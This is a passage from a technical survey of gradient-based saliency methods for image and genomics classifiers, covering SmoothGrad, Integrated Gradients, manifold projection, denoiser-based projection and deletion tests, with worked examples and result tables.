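Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can greatly change its saliency map. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) summarise the evidence in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that its gradient explanation changes greatly while the predicted class stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that minimal changes can produce almost any map the attacker wants, and traced this to the curvature of the network's output.

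Curvature describes how quickly the gradient changes. The Hessian H is the matrix of a function's second derivatives. For a small change δ in the input,

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ + ½ δ · Hδ.

The gradient changes in proportion to δ, but curvature changes the output in proportion to δ². For example, f = x₁ + 50x₂² has the gradient (1, 0) at x₂ = 0, so only the first feature seems to matter. If x₂ rises to 0.05, the gradient becomes (1, 5) and the second feature looks five times as important as the first, although the output has risen by only 0.125. With a thousand or more pixels, an attacker has many such directions to choose from.

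Srinivas and colleagues measure this risk by dividing the size of the Hessian (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) by the length of the gradient. In the example, this ratio is 100 at x₂ = 0. Multiplying it by the step of 0.05 gives 5, meaning the gradient changes by five times its original length. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero inside every linear region and undefined at the borders, so researchers often study a smooth substitute called softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. For softplus itself, the ratio of the second derivative to the first is at most β, so a smaller β allows less curvature.

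Stable predictions don't rule out high curvature. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that even adversarial training, which explicitly keeps predictions constant under small input changes, doesn't guarantee that the gradient varies smoothly.

Successful attacks don't prove that gradients resemble white noise. An attacker looks for the direction in which the gradient changes most, but a gradient that resembled white noise would change completely in almost any direction. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the curvature lay in one direction, adding random noise to the image would typically change the gradient only about 1/388 (1/√150,528) as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. A saliency map can therefore be easy to manipulate and still hardly change under ordinary camera noise.

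## Does averaging gradients give a better explanation?

If an invisible change to an image sharply changes the input gradient, an obvious remedy is to average the gradient over many similar inputs. SmoothGrad averages over random noise, and Integrated Gradients averages along a path. Both can cancel rapid fluctuations in the gradient, but averaging doesn't change the component normal to the data manifold, because that derivative is the same everywhere.

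### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a line so short that its two ends looked identical and the classifier gave the correct class throughout. The derivatives for the three colour values of a single pixel still fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. They concluded that a local average is more meaningful than the derivative at one point, and proposed

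SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)],

where each ε is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommend setting σ to between 10 and 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and using about 50 noisy copies, because the maps hardly changed when they used more.

Their evidence was a visual comparison on a random sample of 200 images, where they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. They also admit that the noise in a raw map could be accurate, since a network might rely on pixels scattered across the image.

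As the number of copies grows, SmoothGrad approaches the exact gradient of a different function. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε).

For each image, the function f_σ averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of that image. SmoothGrad therefore explains f_σ exactly, and how well it explains f depends on how much f_σ differs from f.

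Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad's value for feature i also equals the covariance between that feature and the output over the noisy copies, divided by the noise variance σ². This ratio is the feature's weight in the linear function that best fits the network's outputs for those copies. A simplified version of LIME, which never computes a gradient, therefore gives the same explanation if it uses enough copies.

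They also prove that the explanation can't change abruptly. If the gradient of f is never longer than G, moving the input by a distance r changes SmoothGrad by at most a constant times Gr/σ. The constant they give, 1/2, is slightly too small. For f = |x|, where G is 1, the smoothed derivative rises at a rate of 0.8/σ at zero. A constant of 1 is enough, so their main conclusion, that more noise guarantees a more stable explanation, still holds.

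### A function with both problems

Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₁) + 20x₂,

and suppose that x₂ = 0 in all the data. The data manifold is then the x₁ axis. On it, f never differs from x₁ by more than 0.01, so an explanation of how f treats real data should give x₁ a derivative of about 1 and ignore x₂.

The raw gradient does neither. Its first entry, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x₁), swings between −9 and 11 as x₁ changes by about 0.003. People attribute this problem to shattered gradients, although depth doesn't cause it here. Its second entry is always 20, but this component is normal to the data manifold and doesn't affect the output for any real input.

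SmoothGrad's averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the cos(1000x₁) term by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). For σ = 0.003 this factor is exp(−4.5), or 0.011, so the swing in the first entry shrinks from 10 to about 0.11, and the entry stays between 0.89 and 1.11. This removes almost all of the oscillation, but the second entry is still 20 because the derivative is 20 at every noisy copy.

These values assume unlimited copies. The individual derivatives for x₁ have a standard deviation of about 7, so averaging 50 copies gives a standard error of about 1, as large as the value being estimated. Reducing this error to 0.11 takes about 4,000 copies.

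### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. For each feature, it multiplies the average derivative on the line by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method also handles saturation. For their function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the derivative is zero at x = 2, but it is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2. The attribution is therefore 2 · 1/2 = 1, the full rise in the output.

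In the two-variable example, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of about 1.008 and x₂ an attribution of 0. Both are right. The rises and falls of the sine wave cancel, so x₁ gets only the total change in the output. The derivative with respect to x₂ is still 20 everywhere on the line, but the method multiplies it by the change in x₂, which is zero.

This second success depends on the baseline and on the direction of the manifold. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), which is off the manifold, x₂ would get −10. Curving paths can keep them close to the data, but even a path that stays on the manifold isn't always enough. In the earlier example of two thermometers that always agree, the model 5x₁ + x₂ gets attributions of 5 and 1 if both readings rise together from 0 to 1. The total of 6 is correct, but the split between the thermometers reflects the normal component, as it does in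 the raw gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms. Besides completeness, they require that a feature the function does not depend on gets zero attribution, and that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attributions. Axioms of this kind concern the function, the input and the baseline, but not where the data lie, so a method can satisfy them all and still reflect sensitivity to inputs that never occur.

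### What does averaging cost?

Averaging gradients multiplies the computation. SmoothGrad usually needs about 50 backward passes per image, and Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 for Integrated Gradients. Combining the two methods, with 200 Integrated Gradients steps for each of 50 noisy copies, takes 10,000 passes.

Too few steps can also give a wrong answer when the gradient fluctuates quickly. In the two-variable example, 200 equal steps give x₁ an attribution of 0.96 instead of 1.008. With 159 steps, almost every step lands near a peak of the derivative, so the attribution is 9.5. We can detect the error because the attributions no longer add up to the change in the output, as completeness requires.

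A more fundamental problem is that the recommended noise is large, at least ten times as strong as the noise Smilkov and colleagues used to demonstrate the fluctuating derivatives. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that it pushes inputs across the decision boundary and significantly lowers classification accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because it picks up large gradients near that boundary. If so, the map also describes inputs that the network assigns to other classes.

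In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) added noise at the 20 per cent level to 1,000 ImageNet images. Every image ended up with some pixel values outside the valid range, and an average of 12.62 per cent of pixel values were invalid. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, adds less noise to pixels close to black or white. This prevents most invalid values, but a noisy photograph is off the manifold even if every pixel value is valid. With the 144 tangent directions that Bordt and colleagues used for CIFAR10, about 95 per cent of the noise's squared length is perpendicular to the manifold.

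SmoothGrad therefore averages over inputs where training does little to constrain the network's output. Averaging can still shrink the gradient's component normal to the manifold if that component changes sign from one noisy copy to the next, but not if it stays constant. This may be why Bordt and colleagues got mixed results for SmoothGrad's alignment with the manifold.

### Differentiation as a filter

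Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse averaging by splitting the network's output into waves of different frequencies. A wave A · sin(kx) has a derivative of size kA, so differentiation amplifies high frequencies. This is why a ripple of height 0.01 can dominate the gradient in the two-variable example. Gaussian noise multiplies each wave by exp(−k²σ²/2), which suppresses high frequencies. The combined factor is

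k · exp(−k²σ²/2).

A wave's contribution to the averaged gradient is small for both very slow and very fast waves and largest at frequency k = 1/σ, which makes SmoothGrad a band-pass filter. The noise level σ therefore determines which frequencies the explanation emphasises, and different levels can give contradictory explanations. At x₁ = π/1000, the derivative for x₁ in the example is −9 without noise, zero at a noise level of about 0.0021 and 0.89 at 0.003. A user who adjusts σ until the map looks sensible could end up with any of these values.

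The paper extends this argument to averages of squared gradients, which it presents as better because squares can't cancel. But for the same reason, noise doesn't suppress the high frequencies in such an average. In the example, the average squared derivative for x₁ is about 51 at a noise level of 0.003 and at any higher level. The explanation of averaging as a filter therefore holds for ordinary SmoothGrad but not for its squared version.

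These frequencies describe how the output varies as a pixel's value changes, whereas a low-pass filter removes spatial frequencies from a finished map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, a network whose output changes sharply will also have gradients with fine spatial patterns.

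### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues treat a smoothed explanation as the gradient of a substitute function, which for SmoothGrad is the blurred network f_σ. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between that gradient and the network's own gradient, summed over the data. The raw gradient therefore has a gap of zero by definition.

In the two-variable example, the squared distance averages about 49, all of it from x₁, even though f and f_σ never differ by more than 0.01. How much this matters depends on the size of the change in x₁ we want to explain. Where the derivative is −9, raising x₁ by 0.001 lowers the output by 0.007, but SmoothGrad predicts a rise. If x₁ rises by 1, SmoothGrad predicts the effect almost correctly, while the raw gradient is useless.

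The experiments estimate the gap from the difference in average spatial frequency between the raw and smoothed maps, which is higher for grainier maps. This estimate is crude because shifting a map sideways by 50 pixels would barely change its frequencies, so the measured gap would be close to zero even though the map now highlighted the wrong pixels. For SmoothGrad, subtracting one map from the other would have measured the gap itself.

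The table shows the average frequencies, with the difference from the raw gradient in brackets. The units are arbitrary.

| Network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.396 (0.007) |
| The same network with smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.205 (0.003) |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.253 (0.010) |
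| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 (0.001) | 0.221 (0.001) |

SmoothGrad reduced the average frequency by 27 per cent in the small ReLU network, but by only 6 per cent in ResNet50 and almost not at all in the vision transformer. Integrated Gradients hardly changed the graininess of any network's maps. So much of the evidence for a trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness comes from one small network.

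The second row shows a different remedy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues replaced every ReLU with softplus, a smooth substitute, and trained the network from the start with β = 0.9. The network's raw gradient was much less grainy than even the smoothed gradient of the ReLU network, and it has no explanation gap because it is the network's own gradient.

The case for smoother units is weaker than this comparison suggests. Training on Imagenette stopped at 60 per cent validation accuracy so that the networks would be similarly accurate, whereas Woerl and colleagues' ResNet18 networks reached at least 87 per cent on the same dataset. Without this limit, the networks with smoother units were less accurate. The benefit also did not extend to vision transformers trained on Imagenette, where gradients were slightly less grainy with ReLU (0.239) than with GELU, a smooth activation function (0.248).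 Replacing the units also creates a new network, so it can't help someone who needs to explain an existing one.

In their additional tests, depth had little effect on the spatial frequencies of trained networks, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalization increased the high frequencies considerably. If shattering through depth were the main cause of grainy maps, we would expect depth to have a clear effect.

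### Adding noise to the weights

NoiseGrad perturbs the network instead of the image. Bykov and colleagues multiply every weight by a random number with mean 1, compute the gradient, and average over about ten such networks. They choose the noise level that lowers accuracy, measured relative to chance, by about 5 per cent. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, using half the usual amount of each.

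These methods were tested on handwritten digits pasted onto random CIFAR10 photographs, so the background carried no information about the class. The table gives averages over 256 test images for a small residual network. Localization measures how well the highest-ranked pixels match the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attribution of randomly removed pixels and the resulting change in the output. Instability is the largest change in the attribution map under small changes to the image.

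| Attribution | Localization | Faithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

Averaging gradients made the maps up to five times as stable and moved them onto the digit. But faithfulness, or how well the maps predicted the network's behaviour, rose by at most 0.03, which is small compared with its standard deviation of about 0.15 across images.

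Noise on the weights doesn't remove a constant normal component either. In the two-variable example, multiplying the weight of 20 by random numbers with mean 1 gives an average of 20. The perturbed networks also share the same trained weights as a starting point, so their average keeps much of what is specific to that network. Averaging over separately trained networks, as Woerl and colleagues suggest, would remove more of it but take far more computation.

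### Reweighting the path

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the path of Integrated Gradients but use the gradient only to decide how to share out each change in the output. At every step, feature i receives the fraction

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / [exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(g_d²/τ)],

where gᵢ is its derivative. A large τ makes the shares nearly equal, and a small τ gives almost everything to the features with the largest derivatives. The authors prove that the part of the instability due to changing shares has an upper bound that falls in proportion to 1/τ, and they found that τ = 3 worked well for several image classifiers.

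In the reported tests across eleven classifiers, the method was on average 47 times as stable as the next best one and about 24 per cent better at locating objects. On deletion and insertion tests, it was only comparable to the best alternative, with an average lead of 0.44 per cent on ImageNet.

Part of the gain in stability comes from how Myana and colleagues measured it. The shares are positive and add up to 1 over tens of thousands of pixels, so the numbers in the map are tiny and can change only by tiny amounts. For ResNet101, the largest change was about 8,000 times smaller than for Integrated Gradients in absolute terms, but 28 times smaller relative to the size of the map and the input. A map that gave every pixel the same value would do even better on stability and noise but explain nothing. Myana and colleagues also warn that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

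The method also makes the manifold problem worse in the two-variable example. The squared derivative for x₂ is always 400, while the one for x₁ never exceeds 121. With τ = 3, x₂ receives almost all of the change of 1.008, even though x₂ is 0 at both ends of the path. Integrated Gradients avoids this error because it multiplies each derivative by the change in the feature, which the new method does not do. A τ of 3 may suit image classifiers and not this function, but even a very large τ would give x₂ half of the total.

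### Can deletion tests settle the question?

Researchers often use deletion tests to find out which attribution is the most faithful. These tests replace the highest-ranked pixels with black, grey or noise and record how quickly the network's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the score may fall simply because the network has never seen images like the altered ones. They turned to axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate this effect from the faults of the attribution or the model.

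The deletion test also has the manifold problem, because replacing pixels moves the image off the manifold, where training has not determined the output. In the disguised loan classifier, setting gender to 0 for the man with an income of 0.5 changes the score by 0.9. Setting either his income or his taxes to 0 changes it by about 200, because the result is an applicant who can't exist. The deletion test would therefore confirm the misleading explanation that gender hardly matters.

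Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. So most of the fall came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, and only about 13 points from lost information.

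They therefore retrained the network after each deletion, the remove-and-retrain procedure that Bordt and colleagues later used, and applied it to three large image datasets. Raw gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, and averaging over 15 noisy copies of each image with SmoothGrad made both methods worse still. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

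These variants are closely related, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad.

Hooker and colleagues observed that the first term is often much smaller than the total. The successful part is then the variance, which measures the fluctuation that SmoothGrad is meant to cancel. A pixel's derivative may fluctuate most where the network detects an object, so the variance could help locate the object. But it is a poor measure of how the output depends on a feature. For a linear model, VarGrad gives zero to every feature, however large its weight.

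The sign of the gradient probably accounts for some of the difference too, since squaring a single gradient raised it slightly above random. The test also uses a retrained network instead of the one that produced the attribution, so it measures which pixels are useful for the task. Bordt and colleagues' ranking ignored the classifier and still beat every attribution they tested, so a ranking can do well on this test without explaining a particular network.

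Without retraining, the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and found that their ranking changed substantially with the replacement. They prove that this happens even for linear models, where Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients are optimal if the test sets features to zero, and raw gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds uniform noise to them. This matches the earlier distinction between contribution and sensitivity. Setting an investment to zero removes its whole contribution, while a random change to it affects the total in proportion to its weight. A deletion test therefore favours methods that measure the same quantity as its replacement does, whether contribution or sensitivity.

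Insertion tests, which restore pixels to an empty image, gave more consistent rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. They conclude that insertion mainly gives high scores to attributions that quickly bring the image back towards that distribution. The starting image is also not neutral, because with most ways of replacing the pixels, the network confidently predicted a class even when nothing of the original image was left. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also reports that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence.

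Picard and colleagues found that the standard replacements that removed more information also moved the images further from the training distribution. They improved on this trade-off with an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. This image has to be computed separately for each network, and pasting parts of it into a photograph still doesn't produce a realistic picture.

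## How can an explanation be kept to the data?

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input can't remove the component normal to the data manifold if that component is the same at every copy. We can subtract it instead, but only if we know which directions are normal to the data. For DNA sequences, we know one such direction exactly at every position.

### DNA sequences

Networks in genomics usually read DNA in one-hot form, with four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so the four always sum to 1. The direction (1, 1, 1, 1) is normal to the data because it is perpendicular to every change that keeps this sum fixed. The gradient's component in that direction has the average of the four derivatives as every entry, so subtracting the average from each derivative removes the component.

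Suppose the derivatives for A, C, G and T are (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3). Subtracting their average, 0.5, gives the corrected gradient (0.4, 0, −0.2, −0.2). The correction doesn't change the predicted effect of replacing one letter with another. Replacing an A with a G lowers the A input by 1 and raises the G input by 1, so the predicted effect is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 before the correction and −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 after it. But on a map that shows only the derivative for the letter present, the score of the A falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

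Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) proposed this correction in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* and tested it on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. They planted motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to, in the sequences, so they knew which letters should matter. They then trained four convolutional networks to recognise sequences with three to five motifs from a chosen set, training each network 50 times from different random weights. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the truth on three measures of similarity, whether the maps came from raw gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

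The correct map isn't known for real measurements of protein binding, so they used the average map of 50 networks instead. At positions with a large normal component, the correction brought a single network's map closer to this average. Much of what it removed therefore varied between networks, as we would expect of noise, although the average map isn't necessarily right.

Majdandzic and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradient and the plane of allowed values, which is 64 degrees in the example above. It exceeded 30 degrees at about 20 to 40 per cent of positions, 45 degrees at 10 to 20 per cent, and 60 degrees at 5 to 15 per cent. They conclude that large angles are pervasive but that the learned function still largely aligns with the plane. The second conclusion is doubtful because the gradients were at most slightly better aligned than random vectors with four entries, which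 exceed these angles in 39, 18 and 6 per cent of cases.

Larger initial weights increased the normal component, which fits the explanation that this component is noise left over from initialization. But training can also change the component. The four numbers sum to 1, not 0, so the normal direction acts as an extra bias, like the pixel fixed at 0.5 discussed earlier.

The corrected gradient's figure of −0.6 is still only a linear estimate of the mutation's effect. A derivative describes a tiny shift towards a mixture, such as 99 per cent A and 1 per cent G, whereas a real sequence has a single letter at each position. Replacing each letter in turn with each of the other three and rerunning the network gives the actual effect without any correction, but for 200 letters it takes 600 extra forward passes.

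The same idea works for a constraint on a network's outputs. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) considers networks that predict an angle by producing a point on a circle. Moving this point outwards leaves the angle unchanged, so its method discards the radial part of the output gradient and keeps the part along the circle.

### Projecting onto an estimated tangent space

For images, nobody knows the normal directions. Anders and colleagues therefore estimate the tangent space at each input and keep only the part of the gradient that lies in it:

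1. Find k perpendicular directions of length 1, q₁, …, q_k, that span the estimated tangent space.
2. Compute the input gradient g.
3. Return (q₁ · g)q₁ + … + (q_k · g)q_k.

Projecting the gradient onto the exact tangent space of the data manifold would completely undo the manipulation that Anders and colleagues devised, because two networks with the same outputs on the manifold have gradients with the same tangent component there.

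For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they used an image's nearest neighbours in the training set to find the directions, by fitting the flat 30-dimensional surface that passes closest to the image and its neighbours. This works only if the neighbours are slight variations of the image. On a circle of radius 1, the line to a neighbour 0.2 radians away deviates from the tangent by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees.

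In CIFAR10, even the nearest neighbours of a photograph are different pictures, so Anders and colleagues used autoencoders instead, one per class. The columns of the decoder's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each code number) are tangent directions, but they aren't perpendicular, and some code numbers hardly affect the image. A singular value decomposition converts the columns into perpendicular directions, ranked by how far a small change in the code moves the image, and the method keeps the highest-ranked ones. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs for images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

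Anders and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the projection and trains the network to change the projected explanations directly. On FashionMNIST, projected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, even when the attacker's training put more than twice as much weight on changing them. The projected maps also looked less noisy, but this is weak evidence that they explain the network better, because even a random vector looks structured after projection.

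Projection and averaging solve different problems. The function from the previous section was x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₁) + 20x₂, with x₂ = 0 in all the data. Projection removes the derivative of 20 for x₂, which SmoothGrad can't do, but leaves the derivative for x₁ swinging between −9 and 11. Averaging the gradient over enough noisy copies of the input and then projecting it gives about (1, 0), the explanation we wanted.

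If the tangent space is estimated with some error, projecting the gradient onto it leaves in part of the normal component, in proportion to that component's length. For the MNIST32 classifier of Bordt and colleagues, the normal component was about three times as long as the tangent component. If the estimated space is tilted 5.7 degrees towards the normal component, the error is about 0.3 times as long as the tangent component, which may be tolerable. For the disguised loan classifier, the normal component has length 1,077 and the tangent component has length 0.9. A tilt of only 0.1 degrees then adds an error of length 1.9, which hides the discrimination again. Projection is therefore least reliable when someone has made the normal component very large.

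### Using a denoiser

A newer way to estimate the projection uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They contain a denoiser, a network D trained to turn a noisy image x into the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. In *Landing with the Score*, Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for data on a smooth manifold, the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser approaches the tangent projection as the noise level σ shrinks. The error is at most a constant times σ|log σ|³.

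This is because the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser equals the covariance of those possible clean images, divided by σ². When the noise is weak, the possible images form a small patch of the manifold around x. Their variance is about σ² in each direction along the manifold and close to zero at right angles to it. Dividing by σ² gives about 1 for tangent directions and 0 for normal ones, so the Jacobian is approximately a projection onto the tangent space.

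We don't have to compute the whole Jacobian. By the chain rule,

∇[f(D(x))] = D′(x)ᵀ ∇f(D(x)),

where D′(x)ᵀ is the transposed Jacobian. One forward and one backward pass through the denoiser and the classifier therefore give an approximately projected gradient. It is also the exact gradient of a combined system that first denoises an image and then classifies it, much as SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of the blurred network.

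Real data lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it, so the result depends on the noise level σ. If the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s in some direction, an ideal denoiser multiplies the derivative in that direction by s²/(s² + σ²). Suppose x₂ in the example varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of always being 0. The derivative of 20 then shrinks to 0.2 at σ = 0.1, to 10 at σ = 0.01, and only to 19.8 at σ = 0.001. The noise must therefore be stronger than the variation we want to ignore but weaker than the variation we want to keep.

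A trained denoiser may also have the wrong derivatives. Kharitenko and colleagues assume that both its outputs and its Jacobian are accurate everywhere near the manifold, which they call a rather strong assumption. Training penalizes only errors in the outputs, and as with the classifier, a tiny ripple in the outputs can mean large errors in the derivatives. But unlike the classifier, the denoiser is trained on images with noise in all directions, so training also constrains its derivatives normal to the manifold.

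*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) tested the approach for steering image generation with a classifier. Passing the gradient back through the denoiser made it much less sensitive to noise, though not as stable as the gradient of a robustly trained classifier. This extra backward pass also used far more memory.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoEdit*, point out that at very low noise a denoiser mostly refines fine textures, so its Jacobian spreads over many small details. Instead of using the Jacobian, they make small random changes to the noise from which a diffusion model generates an image, and find the main directions in which the resulting images differ from the original. This is essentially the nearest-neighbour method with generated neighbours, so it doesn't need a densely sampled training set. They use the directions to edit images, and Kharitenko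 and colleagues use their denoiser to solve optimisation problems. Neither group tests whether the projection improves attributions for a classifier.

### Off-manifold baselines and paths

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a black baseline to the photograph, so the images along the way are copies of the photograph with every pixel darkened by the same factor. When the data manifold is curved, a straight line between two points on it leaves the manifold. For example, the midpoint of the line between two points a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 1 is only 0.71 from the centre.

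The baseline itself is often off the manifold, as an all-black image is for a network trained on photographs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, list the choice of baseline and off-manifold inputs among the causes of distorted explanations in weather and climate models. They tested explanations on a network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system defined by three known equations, which let them calculate the correct sensitivities and attributions. The network's forecasts accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data, yet its explanations could be furthest from the correct ones where its forecasts were best.

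Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replace the straight line with a path on the surface that an autoencoder has learned. For any path γ(t) from the baseline to the input, feature j receives

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(γ(t)) · γ′ⱼ(t) dt,

and the attributions still add up to the change in the output. The method encodes the baseline and the input, and starts with evenly spaced codes z₀, …, z_T on the straight line between the two. It then adjusts the codes in between to minimise

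‖g(z₁) − g(z₀)‖² + … + ‖g(z_T) − g(z_{T−1})‖²,

where g is the decoder. This makes the steps between successive images small and equal, so the decoded path approximates a geodesic, a shortest path on the surface. In one example, a dog's nose appeared first and the other features followed, whereas on the straight line the whole dog brightened at once.

Zaher and colleagues tested this on photographs of pets and flowers. In the table below, instability is again the largest change in the map under small changes to the image. Infidelity is the squared error from using the attributions to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. Lower is better for both. Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one.

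| Attribution | Instability, pets | Infidelity, pets | Instability, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

They also altered images slightly so that their Integrated Gradients maps resembled those of other images. On the pet images, the maps before and after the attack had a structural similarity of 0.36 to 0.48 for Integrated Gradients and 0.86 to 0.91 for the new method. However, the attack targeted Integrated Gradients, so an attack designed for the new method might change its maps more.

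These are large improvements, but it isn't clear how much the geodesic contributes to them. An autoencoder removes some of the noise from an image before the path begins, which should make any explanation based on it more stable. The table also leaves out a simpler method that decodes the straight line between the two codes. In one of the published examples, this method gave nearly the same map as the geodesic.

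As the thermometer example showed, a path on the manifold doesn't remove the normal component of the gradient. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space at every point of the path would remove it, giving the two thermometers attributions of 3 each instead of 5 and 1. Anders and colleagues define a projected version of Integrated Gradients, but they keep the straight path. Since its points are usually off the manifold, they project every gradient onto the tangent space at the input.

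The baseline causes another problem. The autoencoder couldn't reproduce plain black or white images, so Zaher and colleagues added such images to its training data. The path can then start at the usual baseline, but the learned surface now extends to images with no pet or flower. The classifier was never trained on the images between the baseline and the pet or flower images, so its gradients there may be as arbitrary as those along a straight line.

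### Paths that follow the network

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also integrate along geodesics, but they measure distance by the explained network instead of a generative model. In their Geodesic Integrated Gradients, the length of a path is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it:

length = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt.

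They argue that the shortest path avoids steep regions, where gradients can inflate attributions. The method doesn't need an autoencoder and explains the original classifier, whereas Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on an autoencoder's reconstructions. But this measure of length does not depend on where the data lie, so nothing keeps the path near the data.

Salek and Enguehard justify the method with a new axiom: the absolute values of the attributions must add up to the absolute change in the output. Their theorem states that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic. The theorem is false for the linear function f = x₁ − x₂. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the line has length 1. No path between these points can be shorter, so the line is a geodesic. But the attributions are 2 and −1, whose absolute values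 add up to 3 instead of 1. Every other path between the points gives the same attributions, because the derivatives are constant.

The axiom is also undesirable because it rules out the correct contributions here, 2 and −1. It likewise rules out any other explanation that contains evidence both for and against a prediction.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem, because the algorithms minimise a different quantity. For inputs with few features, Salek and Enguehard connect each data point to its nearest neighbours, multiply the length of each connection by the size of the gradient along it, and find the path with the smallest total. For images, they start from the straight line and push it away from regions where the gradient is large, with a penalty for moving too far.

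The image version was tested on 100 photographs with a ConvNeXt classifier. Between 1 and 65 per cent of the pixels were masked, starting with the highest-ranked. The scores were the resulting drops in the predicted class's probability and log-odds, so higher scores are better.

| Attribution | Probability score | Log-odds score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |
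| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |

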